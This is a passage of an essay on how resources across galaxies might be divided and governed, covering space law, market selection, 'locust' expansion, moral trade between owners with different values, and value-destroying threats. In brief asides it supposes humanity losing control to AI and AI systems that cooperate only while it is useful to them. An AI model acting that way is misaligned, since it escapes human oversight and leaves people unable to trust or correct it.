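Lawyers disagree about whether private owners could claim what governments cannot. *Capitalism and the cosmos* (Brookings Register, 2025), an opinion piece, calls the treaty's vagueness on private claims a loophole. But a private title is worth little without a court to uphold it, and a country whose courts kept everyone else off part of Mars might in effect be appropriating it. Collins accepts that the treaty treats Mars as common property, but suggests that the ban might cover only claims to a whole planet, which seems a strained reading.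 He reads the later Moon Agreement the same way, though it expressly bars ownership of any part of the surface. By his count, only seven countries had ratified that agreement.

Ownership of extracted material is also disputed. TechCrunch's *Who gets to inherit the stars?* describes a 2015 US law under which a company can't own the Moon but can own whatever it extracts from it. This gives a miner some security without anyone claiming territory. But if nobody can own a deposit until they dig it up, everyone has a reason to dig before their rivals do, so the rule recreates the race on a smaller scale.

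Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, argue that countries increasingly reject the idea of space as a global commons, which makes the idea less useful as a basis for new rules. The Outer Space Treaty stops countries from claiming empty places but provides no other way of assigning them. That gap would matter in other galaxies too, although nobody wrote the treaty with them in mind.

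### Why the first division still matters

A bad first division might not matter much if people could trade afterwards. According to Collins's summary, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that resources end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first, as long as bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a galaxy is worth 60 to Earl as a home for his copies and 40 to the conservationist as a nature reserve. Earl keeps the galaxy if he owns it first. If the conservationist does, he can buy it from her for 50, which leaves both better off, so his copies fill the galaxy in either case.

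But in the second case she also has 50 to spend on protecting other galaxies. An initial division that hardly affects how one galaxy is used can therefore greatly affect how the rest are used. And if she had started with no wealth, she could not have bid for any of them.

Suppose ten identical lifeless galaxies are all the wealth there is, and that both people have linear values. She wants each galaxy untouched, and he wants each full of copies, so the number filled equals the number he owns. No trade could make both of them better off, so all eleven possible divisions are efficient. They have no reason to move from one division to another even if bargaining is costless, so whoever makes the first division decides how many galaxies stay empty and how many are filled.

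The long delays between galaxies would also make bargaining difficult, so most trading would have to happen before anyone left, among people who had never seen what they were selling.

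## Do owners with good values keep their share?

Suppose the conservationist, her neighbour who wants to create happy people, and Earl initially receive the same number of galaxies, and everyone respects their titles. A million years later, the neighbour could still have hardly anything left for creating happy people. She might have spent her wealth faster than Earl spent his, made worse bets, or lost it to somebody stronger.

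### How shares change without theft

Take two owners who begin with equal wealth and each earn 3% a year. One spends 1% of her wealth every year and the other spends nothing, so hers grows by about 2% a year and his by 3%. After $t$ years, his share of their combined wealth is

$$\frac{1.03^t}{1.03^t + 1.02^t},$$

which is about 73% after 100 years and 99% after 500. The spender is not poor by then. If growth could continue for that long, she would be about 20,000 times as rich as when she started. But if they both wanted the same galaxies, he could outbid her for nearly all of them. Economists speak of *market selection* when some owners' share of wealth grows because of how they save, invest or take risks.

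Bad forecasts can shrink an owner's share, just as spending can. Suppose that every year a new type of engine either works or fails, with equal chances, and owners can bet on the result. One owner correctly puts the chance of success at 50%, and another puts it at 60%. In a simple model from Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, owners divide their investments in proportion to their beliefs. Each success multiplies the optimist's wealth, relative to her rival's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One success and one failure together multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the two owners start with equal wealth, and successes and failures are equally common, she holds less than 2% of their combined wealth after 200 years.

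Blume and Easley combine saving and forecasting in a *survival index*. For owner $i$ it is

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log \frac{\rho_s}{\rho_s^i}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures patience. An owner with a $\beta_i$ of 0.99 values consumption next year 1% less than the same consumption now. The true probability of outcome $s$ is $\rho_s$, and $\rho_s^i$ is the probability owner $i$ gives it. The sum is 0 for an owner who is exactly right and about 0.02 for the optimist. If an owner's index is below the highest one, their consumption falls towards zero. Patience can make up for mistakes. If the optimist's $\beta$ were 0.99 and her rival's 0.96, his consumption would fall towards zero even though she was still wrong about the engines.

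The index does not depend on what the owners enjoy or think is good. But the model assumes that each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last, so it does not cover owners with linear values. Suppose an altruist who values every galaxy equally can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it. Each bet raises her expected holdings by 20%, so by her own standards it makes sense to keep betting. After ten bets, she has a 99.4% chance of owning nothing and a 0.6% chance of owning 1,024 times what she started with. If a thousand altruists each made ten such bets independently, about six would win every time, and together they would hold about six times what the whole group started with.

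The results also require owners to be able to trade claims on every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that without such a complete set of markets, people's tastes can affect who survives, and accurate forecasters may not win. In the model used in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), the best forecaster of average growth dominates if the owners differ in nothing else. But different kinds of mistake can interact, so that people who get the direction of a correlation wrong sometimes survive while people who get it right but overestimate its strength die out. According to *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), an owner so overconfident that they give no weight to something that can happen risks losing everything with no way to recover.

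In the first example, the saver's share rises because new wealth keeps appearing and he keeps buying more of it. Once every galaxy has an owner and technology has stopped improving, there is nothing new to buy. Suppose he and the other owner then each hold a fixed 100 units of fuel. She burns one unit a year and he burns none. After 99 years he has 99% of the fuel that remains, but she has already used 99 units for what she wanted. Over all time they get 100 units each, so his saving doesn't reduce the amount she gets.

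Patient owners can also gain without growth. In Blume and Easley's model, the total available each year has an upper limit, and the results may fail if the total grows too quickly. Impatient owners end up with almost nothing in that model because they sell their future. For example, the neighbour might sell Earl the next thousand years of her galaxies' starlight so that she can support more people today. A ban on selling or pledging shares, like the one suggested in the online reply to AI 2040, would prevent this. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that restrictions such as borrowing limits can make people better off when they disagree about what will happen. Both sides of a bet may expect to win and so agree to it, even though it could ruin one of them.

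Patience favours good values if good owners are unusually patient, and some probably would be. A person who cares as much about happy lives in a million years as about happy lives today has a strong reason to save, while a person who mainly wants a comfortable life for herself will spend sooner. But Earl could be just as patient if he wanted his copies to run for as long as possible. And the spender in the first example might be giving away 1% of her wealth each year to relieve suffering, in which case she would lose nearly her whole share to a man who had helped nobody. His savings could do good only when somebody spent them, and by then they might belong to heirs who wanted something else.

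### Copying whatever works

Owners whose property rights are insecure face harsher pressures. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition could gradually remove whatever makes life worth living. Minds that run as software might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until a productive civilisation contained nobody who felt anything. Or they might still have feelings but do nothing except work. Bostrom thought preventing this in the long run would take a singleton.

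In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away or take up farming, or they died. Software minds might one day compete for work similarly, and the ones that spread might be those that enjoy their jobs more or are more afraid of doing them badly.

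Modern life may make such pressures look weaker than they are. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels. They could probably gain by relaxing the rules, but no rival has replaced them for failing to do so. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Average incomes are now far above what people need to survive, but they may fall back if growth ends and populations keep rising. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the practices that suit any one stage, but there could be enough time if technology stopped changing.

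An owner with good values might keep her share by copying whatever strategies work for her rivals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the claim that she can the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Imagine that her rival wants only paperclips. If he builds fast probes, so does she, and if he saves for a million years, she saves too. They differ only at the end, when he makes paperclips and she makes happy lives. If she starts with 30% of all resources, she should end up with about 30%.

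An owner with good values does not have to be a good worker or soldier herself to keep her share. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are meant to protect. Parents can hire a guard for their children even if nobody in the family could fight off a burglar. Similarly, people who could not compete with machines at any job might own machines that competed on their behalf, as long as the machines really served them.

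### Expanding first and doing good later

Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who applied it to space in 2012. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to expand at about the same time. One turns star systems into homes for rich, happy lives. The other has *expansion-only values*, which favour growth and the capture of resources for their own sake. Writers on the subject call such settlers "locusts". Shulman argued that the first civilisation need not lose to the locusts, even though locusts never stop to make anyone happy. Its settlers can also race to the most distant galaxies within reach and start producing happiness only once they have them.

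Shulman estimated that giving a self-copying probe instructions to create happy lives later might slow it by around one part in a trillion. Any such probe needs engines, shielding, equipment for building more probes, and an enormous store of data for navigation and construction. The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to the data, and the rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data store. By the time the locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the good settlers would be 0.01 light years behind. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive about four days late, so leaving a week earlier would more than make up for it. Shulman expected random events, such as collisions with meteorites, to matter much more.

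The reachable universe is finite, so settlement would end long before the faster settlers got far enough ahead to surround the slower ones. In an infinite universe they would eventually do so, and even this handicap would be fatal. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to leave little variation for selection to act on.

The one part in a trillion covers only what it takes to carry the instructions. Carlsmith supposes that locusts could go 1% faster by burning each galaxy as soon as they reached it. Over 10 billion light years, they would then gain about 100 million years on settlers who refused to do the same. Shulman accepted that good settlers would burn some resources early on, when a little extra speed might win them many more galaxies. They would burn less as the universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies. Their losses would depend on how much speed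 they gained by burning a galaxy, and Sandberg's work suggests that they would gain very little at speeds already close to that of light.

Hanson, commenting on Shulman's argument, agreed that patient settlers could end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources if they controlled a large fraction of the early frontier. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, because they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and wait to use an oasis until it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. One reply was that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient person.

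Other commenters raised objections. One pointed out that the plan fails if mutants arise that spread faster, or if settlers must use everything they have to defend what they have captured. Somebody would also have to pay for happiness that did not benefit them personally. Shulman thought this last point might even favour the good settlers, because few people would be excited about paying for locusts, whereas probes with a purpose could defend their makers or send back information.

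The same commenter worried that the probes themselves might suffer. If a probe that ran out of energy between the stars felt something like starvation, the expansion could contain more misery than happiness. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with relatively little room for computation, so whatever they felt would be tiny compared with what settlers could create later. The commenter accepted that he had been at least somewhat too pessimistic. Shulman's reply would not reassure someone who thinks that no amount of later happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

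If all this works, a locust civilisation and a good one that start out equal would each end up with about half of the reachable universe. Even if the value the good settlers create is proportional to the resources they hold, they would achieve about half of what they could have achieved alone.

### Races that nobody wants, and rivals who want to race

If Earl and the neighbour burn galaxies to get ahead of each other, neither wants the waste, but they may not trust each other enough to stop. Carlsmith thinks better technology for making and checking promises could end many such races. He treats locusts as a different problem, because a locust wants to burn galaxies and so would not sign a treaty to stop. If it also likes building weapons, it would not sign an arms treaty. Good settlers who slowed down in the hope that locusts would do the same would lose.

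Locusts could arise without anyone creating them on purpose. People who come to love growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over people who see it only as a means, so competition can push ordinary values in that direction. One response is to forbid the creation of locusts, but this carries the dangers of suppressing competition.

Carlsmith lists several other ways copying could fail. Good people may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, even when a rival is winning by doing so. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, so copying it would bring about what they were trying to prevent. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, while their rivals have none. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. And a reckless group may move faster than one that stops to think, even if the reckless group would, on reflection, be horrified by its own behaviour.

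Colonies that care about their successors' values could also grow more slowly. Suppose a good colony uses 2% of its resources to check that each new colony shares its values, while its rival accepts whatever successors it gets. If the good colonies then grow 2% less per generation, the loss hardly matters when settlers launch directly at distant galaxies, but after a thousand short hops they would have about two billionths as much as their rivals. However, the rival's descendants a thousand generations later may want nothing that its founders wanted.

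Some of these differences could favour good values instead. A group that never breaks its promises may attract allies, and a cruel group may also have things it refuses to sacrifice. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century, which is mildly encouraging, but Carlsmith doubts that a hundred years has tested more than a small part of the possible political systems.

### Attack and defence

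Keeping a share is much easier if defence is cheap. Suppose the neighbour and a locust each hold 100 units of resources, and the locust spends everything on weapons. If she needs $k$ units of defence for each unit of attack, she has

$$100 \times (1 - k)$$

units left for happy lives. If defence is a hundred times as cheap as attack, she can use 99 units as she likes. If they cost the same, she can keep the locust out but has nothing left for anyone to enjoy. If attack is cheaper, she loses her territory as well.

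She also has to defend many places at once. Suppose her 100 units are 100 galaxies, too far apart to help one another, and the locust sends its whole force against one of them. That galaxy would have to hold off an attacker with 100 times its resources. The locust would use up some of its strength on the journey, but if it travelled at close to the speed of light, she would have very little warning. A slight advantage for defence might not be enough.

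A large defensive advantage would let owners ignore their rivals. Assadi suggests that the people of the Andaman Islands had something like this before ships could reach them, so they could go on hunting and gathering while farmers took over most of the good land elsewhere. The expansion of the universe should eventually give groups of galaxies the same protection, but only after tens of billions of years. An owner hoping to last until then would have to compete hard and give up a lot of consumption. Strong defences would also protect bad owners, including one who filled a galaxy with misery.

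Nobody knows which side the physics of space favours. People often assure Carlsmith that defence will have the advantage, and he is surprised by how confident they are. Assadi also leaves the question open, but shows how much depends on it. Three things might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government ($W$), strong coordination among many powers ($C$), or a strong advantage for defence ($D$). If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

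$$P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C).$$

He gives no numbers. If each of these probabilities were 50%, an evolutionary future would have at least a 12.5% chance. To bring this minimum below 1% with three equal probabilities, someone would have to be at least 78% confident that each safeguard would appear if the ones before it had not. The true chance could be higher, because a world government might have the power to restrain competition and still fail to use it well. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

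### What a fully competitive world might contain

In a keynote talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a world without any limits on competition might still contain values we would recognise. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything on Earth, in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for others, and when a species becomes very common, its rivals do well by specialising against it.

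On this view, human values are themselves a product of harsh competition. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who do not, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to explore. Societies later turned such drives into ideas like duty and justice, which help many strangers work together. Millidge thinks that a society of many AI systems might develop similar values, as long as no single system is stronger than all the others combined.

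It matters a great deal whether the parties expect to meet again. Suppose two traders each gain 3 whenever both keep a bargain. If one cheats, he gains 5 that time, but from then on they don't trust each other and gain only 1 each per meeting. If the chance of another meeting is always $\delta$, honesty pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

that is, when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Two colonies that will be neighbours for a billion years easily meet this condition. Settlers who pass each other once on the way to different galaxies do not, unless news of their behaviour gets around.

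Some of the other conditions that gave rise to human values might not hold for AI systems. Millidge suggests that people follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. A mind with enough computing power could work out each case, and might cooperate for as long as it was useful without valuing cooperation. Systems that could read one another's minds might not need trust. Others might merge instead of trading.

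Several commenters on the talk thought that even successful cooperation would leave out what matters. One argued that an ally who will betray you as soon as it benefits them is not a friend, however long the alliance lasts. Another noted that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. A third pointed to how humans have treated weaker creatures. Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition produced goodness in human evolution but does not do so reliably, and that future cooperation might not include humans or match the values we think of as good.

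Carlsmith is also unsure how bleak a locust world would be. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they might well be conscious too. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that strong agents would be kind to weak ones who had nothing to offer. There could be constant change and variety, but also war and a great deal of suffering. He compares the result to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He thinks a locust world could easily be bad enough that we should not simply let competition run.

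Even if a competitive world contained much good, it would probably fall far short of the best possible world. Forethought grants that a process can hit a narrow target without anyone aiming at it. Nobody planned for birds to fly, but they can because flying helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Without some such explanation, though, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if competition produced a world close to the best possible.

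Forethought doubts that the world would become nearly as good as it could be if everyone pursued what was best for them. People who were only trying to get richer themselves have made the world as a whole much richer, because trade benefits both sides. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, just as a human cannot find out what it is like to be a bat without ceasing to be human. Self-interested people would not create such minds unless they got something in return, and might instead create servants whose lives were barely worth living. They might also be wrong about what was good for them.

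The other possible explanation is that some good things are useful for almost any purpose. Even locusts need knowledge and impressive engineering, so if these are valuable in themselves, a locust world has some value. But people who want something only as a means usually stop once they have enough. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob only wants to be well read, so Alice will end up with many more books. A locust would fund science while it helped with expansion, then put the resources into more probes. Some useful things may also be bad in themselves. If fear made software minds work harder, a competitive world might produce a lot of fear.

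## What can trade between owners with different values achieve?

Owners who compete for resources can also bargain over how to use them. The conservationist could pay Earl to run his copies in a lifeless galaxy instead of a living one, even if she never convinces him that they are a waste of starlight.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a lot about animals and a little about poverty, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. She offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each gives something up, and both think the deal is worth it. Two charities that swap a car for a website are making an ordinary trade, because they would want to swap even if they had the same moral views.

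### A deal between opponents

People can trade even when they directly disagree about an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, and both people like Oxfam. Suppose each values a dollar for their own campaign at 1, a dollar for the other campaign at −1, and a dollar for Oxfam at 0.6. If both fund their campaigns, each scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. If both give to Oxfam instead, each scores 2,000 × 0.6 = 1,200.

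The deal can still be worth making when both donors are somewhat overconfident. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the two campaign donations together as much as $500 for their own side. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so Ord calculates that each should still accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

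But either could do better by cheating. If Christopher gives to Oxfam as promised and Rebecca secretly funds her campaign, she scores 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 and he scores 600 − 1,000 = −400. Ord suggests they could show each other receipts, make a series of small deals, or each put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the agreement.

It is harder for Christopher to know what Rebecca would have done without the deal. If she had always meant to give her money to Oxfam, he has abandoned his campaign for nothing. Receipts can't settle this, and Ord thinks contract law can't either. The chance of a deal can also encourage bad behaviour. Somebody who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop.

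A moral trade only has to look good to the people who make it. Ord admits that it could make the world worse by other people's moral views, though he thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. His argument is less reassuring about those who can't take part, such as the animals in a nature reserve or the software minds in a privately owned galaxy.

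### Where the gains come from

Deals over galaxies could bring much larger gains than deals over donations. In Forethought's main example, most people want something like the common-sense utopia and would be almost fully satisfied with one that filled the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy, each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

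Suppose the utilitarians start with 1% of every galaxy, including our own. Without a deal, they can achieve about 1% of what they want. If they swap their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, they can achieve nearly 100%. The majority gets the remaining 1% of the Milky Way, which it may prefer to billions of galaxies it has no use for. It could probably demand much more, though, because the utilitarians would still gain enormously from the deal.

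The swap also assumes that the majority does not mind what happens far away. Some of its members might want the other galaxies left empty, or might object to the kinds of minds the utilitarians want to create there. If they don't mind, people could turn the deal into a general rule, as in *Stratified Utopia*, where ordinary values get nearby resources and more exotic values get distant ones.

Owners may also want different kinds of resources. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants only the energy of stars. If each starts with half of the planets and half of the stars, a swap gives each twice as much of what it wants. Owners can also trade because some are more patient than others. Someone who mainly wants to help people alive today could sell a claim on a distant galaxy to someone who is happy to wait.

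Owners can also trade because they have different attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation might be unable to find out in advance whether aliens had already settled a distant region. Suppose a claim to ten galaxies there has a 50% chance of being worthless. A cautious owner might exchange it for four galaxies that are certainly empty. A buyer with linear values would accept the trade, because the claim is worth five galaxies on average.

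Other reasons to trade might weaken. Investors now trade partly because they disagree about the future, and Forethought expects superintelligent advice to reduce such disagreements. But the same technology could make trade much easier. Each owner could have a huge number of AI delegates searching for good deals, and AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. Most of these contracts would probably be claims on resources nobody had reached yet.

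Two owners can also benefit from using the same resources together. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. They could fill a whole galaxy with people who are both blissful and wise, instead of each taking half. The conservationist and her neighbour might similarly agree to keep every living planet wild and run happy software minds on the energy of stars with no life around them.

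### When both sides want everything

Trade achieves much less when both sides have linear values and want the same resources. Suppose two owners each have 50 of the 100 available units of energy, and each scores 1 for every unit that goes to her own ideal use. Without a deal, each scores 50. Now suppose that some shared use is a fraction $h$ as good as the ideal by each owner's values. If they put all 100 units into it, each scores $100h$, so the deal multiplies her score by

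$$\frac{100h}{50} = 2h.$$

If $h$ is 0.4, both lose by sharing. If it is 0.6, each scores 60, a gain of 20%. Neither can score more than 100, so two equal owners can at most double what they get, and they come close to doubling it only if a single use is nearly ideal for both.

Forethought thinks such a use is unlikely to exist for most pairs of linear views. If each view's best use of a galaxy is very specific, a compromise will probably be poor on both. Similarity between the views may not help. Two groups might agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. They would want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and either might gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

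A minority can sometimes gain much more from trade than an equal partner could. Suppose a minority owns one unit of resources and a majority owns the other 99. There might be a compromise use that is 99.5% as good as the majority's ideal by the majority's values, and half as good as the minority's ideal by the minority's values. If both groups used all their resources this way, the majority would score 99.5 instead of 99, and the minority would score 50 instead of 1. Something like this could happen with the welfare of software minds. If most owners hardly cared about it but could improve it with very little sacrifice, a small group that did care could give them resources in exchange for doing so.

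But a minority that needs whole galaxies for something nobody else values can't rely on this. If all the other owners also have linear values, it will end up with roughly the share it started with, and trade won't bring about a mostly great future by its standards. An exception is a goal that every owner shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that pooling resources for such a goal could benefit all the owners, even if their values are linear.

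The minority would do better if most people were easily satisfied. Imagine 1,000 equal owners, of whom 900 are happy to sell their distant galaxies. The other 100 have linear values and buy equal amounts. Each buyer would then own about 1% of the distant galaxies, instead of the 0.1% she started with. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. The altruists would still have to agree about what is good. Forethought also warns that wealth and reflection could give many more people linear values, including selfish ones. The 900 sellers might then bid against the altruists instead of selling to them.

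### Dividing the future instead of fighting for it

People may also want to trade before anyone owns anything. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two groups racing to build the first AGI, where the winner will control everything. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering, even if this means destroying most wild habitats. Each group values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each group.

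A compromise could be better for both sides. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then get rid of 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side thinks this is 60% as good as victory, both should prefer it to a coin toss.

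The terms depend on each side's chance of winning. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance. They will then refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, while the welfarists will accept anything above 20. In Tomasik's example, the best available deals give the ecologists a value $E$ and the welfarists a value $W$, where

$$E = 100 - \frac{W^2}{100}.$$

Nash bargaining then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, but Tomasik admits that this is "might makes right". A good cause with few supporters will get little, so he thinks a movement that expects to grow should not settle too early for too little.

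People with linear values value a certain 4% of everything as much as a 4% chance of all of it, so Tomasik treats such rivals as if they already owned shares in proportion to their chances. If one prefers planets and the other prefers stars, both can gain by trading, just as owners can. But if one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, they gain nothing by replacing the gamble with a fixed split, unless fighting would use up resources.

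Some people would even prefer to fight. Suppose somebody thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter available, a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2 to them, while a guaranteed half is worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. At the other extreme, compromise works like insurance for a person who only wants one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of winning the race, but the others would have to give up very little to grant her wish.

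Tomasik suggests that people may still fight, despite the benefits of compromise, because each side overestimates its chances of winning or tries to deceive the other about its strength. If winning is worth 100 and both groups think they have a 70% chance of it, a deal worth 60 to each looks worse than fighting.

They may also be unable to trust each other. Suppose both groups sign the deal and the ecologists then win the race. They can now get 100 by breaking their promise instead of 60 by keeping it, and nobody is left who can punish them. If the welfarists expect this, they have no reason to sign. Moral motives may not prevent it, either. Ord notes that if nobody could enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't hurt their reputation, most people who judge actions only by their consequences would think it wrong to keep their side. So even a sincere altruist might break the agreement, because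 she could do more good with the whole universe than with her share.

The deal therefore has to bind both sides before either wins. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Each group could get its own region, or every probe could carry instructions for the same compromise, so that nobody could cheat by taking more than their share of territory.

Renegotiating later would be very slow. A parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and many others, would need about 110 million years to hear from the edge and send back a decision. Owners who broke the rules could destroy any inspectors sent to their galaxy. Tomasik suggests that supporters of each side could live in every galaxy and watch one another, but he thinks it would be very hard to keep the goals of learning machines fixed for billions of years. If Finnveden,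 Riedel and Shulman are right that institutions run by AI could keep such goals fixed that long, his plan looks more realistic.

### Threats

If people can make binding promises, they can also make binding threats. A *value-destroying threat* is a commitment to make things worse by another party's values unless that party gives something up. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could commit to mistreating many animals unless he hands over resources, which she would use for something he thinks is worthless.

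*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs in extortion resemble those in bargaining over gains from trade. Suppose Bob's future is worth 100 to him. Alice can reduce it to 40 by giving up 5 herself, and she demands 30 to leave it alone. If Bob agrees, he keeps 70 and she gains 30, so both do better than if she carried out the threat. Unlike in trade, Bob is worse off than if he had never met Alice, because he would then have had 100.

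Alice would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, so Bob might not believe her unless she had bound herself to do it. He could also bind himself never to pay, which would remove her reason to threaten him. But if each made their commitment before learning of the other's, she would have to carry out the threat even though neither of them wanted that.

Threats could do enormous harm even if people rarely carried them out. Suppose that 1% of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the other 99% is put to the best possible use. If a unit of resources spent on the worst outcomes does $w$ times as much harm as a unit spent on the best outcomes does good, the value of the future is

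$$0.99 - 0.01w.$$

If goods and bads weigh equally, this is 0.98, so threats reduce the value of the future by only two percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill gives both cases. Bads could weigh more because a moral view gives priority to preventing suffering, or because misery turns out to take fewer resources to produce than happiness.

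A much smaller weight on bads could cancel the gains from trade between linear owners. When $h$ was 0.6, the shared use raised each owner's score from 50 to 60. If one of the 100 units went to carrying out threats and bads weighed ten times as much as goods, the score would fall to 99 × 0.6 − 10, or about 49. Both owners would have done better without the deal if they also avoided the threats. On views that count good and bad things on separate curves, even a smaller amount of misery could be disastrous.

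Good people could also lose most of their resources to threats that are never carried out. They may refuse to threaten others but be willing to give up a lot to prevent suffering, which makes them attractive targets. Forethought thinks preventing threats is worth a lot of effort and sacrifice. But it has not studied the problem in depth, and says there is little public writing about it, partly because drawing attention to threats can make them more likely.

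### Could a law prevent them?

Most legal systems already forbid some threats. Threatening violence is often a crime, and the law recognises that a person may sign a contract under duress, with no reasonable alternative. A power that could enforce contracts across the galaxies could presumably punish extortion too. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented value-destroying threats, or that such a system would be stable. Existing laws allow some such threats, which suggests to them that the line may be very hard to draw objectively. For example, Bob does nothing illegal if he tells Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money.

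Property rights would not prevent Alice from mistreating animals in her own galaxy, because doing so takes nothing that belongs to Bob. They might even protect her, since Bob would have no right to enter her galaxy and stop her.

A law against demanding payment would also prohibit some useful trades. Suppose an owner holds cruel contests in her galaxy, and Bob pays her to stop. If she enjoys the contests and would have held them anyway, this is a moral trade that makes the world better by his standards. If she started them only because she expected him to pay, it is extortion. To tell which it is, a court would have to determine what she would have done if Bob had not existed, which might require reading her mind. Christopher faced a similar problem when he had to guess what Rebecca would have done without a deal.

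A simpler law would forbid the cruelty itself, whatever the owner's motive. This seems more promising, but people would still disagree about what counts as harm. The conservationist thinks it is terrible to settle a wild galaxy, so an owner could extort money from her by preparing to settle one. If the law forbade everything that somebody thought was terrible, owners could hardly use their resources at all. If it covered only extreme suffering, some threats would remain legal. People who profited from threats, or who wanted to be cruel, might refuse to accept the law.

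There may be ways to make threats less tempting. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that people with shared values have less reason to threaten one another, because carrying out a threat would also hurt whoever made it. People could also hide what they care about, so that nobody knew which threat would work best, but this would make trade harder. Victoria and Paul could agree on a deal only because each knew what mattered to the other.

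A singleton could enforce a ban on threats more reliably than a group of independent powers. If it owned everything, it would also have no reason to extort resources from anyone. But it could still threaten people to make them obey, and no higher court could stop it. Under majority rule, a majority could threaten to ban what a minority valued most unless the minority gave way on something else. Rivals might also use threats while negotiating over who would control the singleton, and so gain more power in it from the start. Once it existed, an alien civilisation might still be able to threaten it.

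A central authority could therefore ban private threats, but someone would have to limit the threats it could make. It could enforce the ban while letting owners trade, without planning how people used every galaxy. Enforcers that could act only against a short list of cruelties would have less to threaten people with than a government that could take away anyone's galaxy. However, whoever could add to the list could use the enforcers to make threats.

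## Why might owners underfund what they all value?

Trade between two owners with linear values who want the same energy can at best double what they get. A larger group can gain far more if all its members value the same thing, even slightly. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Like Earl, each would love to fill his galaxy with copies of himself, which he values at 1,000. Other people's copies are worth nothing to him. He values a galaxy of happy people at only 1, but he values it that much whoever owns it. Each person scores 1,000 if they all make copies, but a million if they all create happy people instead.

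Any one owner could do slightly better still by making copies while the other 999,999 create happy people. If they all reason this way, the galaxies fill with copies, and each owner gets a thousandth of what he could have had.

The example comes from Forethought's 2026 article on *moral public goods*, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. The happy galaxies fit this definition because the owners want them to exist, even though they will never visit most of them. Clean air, by contrast, is an ordinary public good because people benefit from breathing it.

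### From poor relief to distant galaxies

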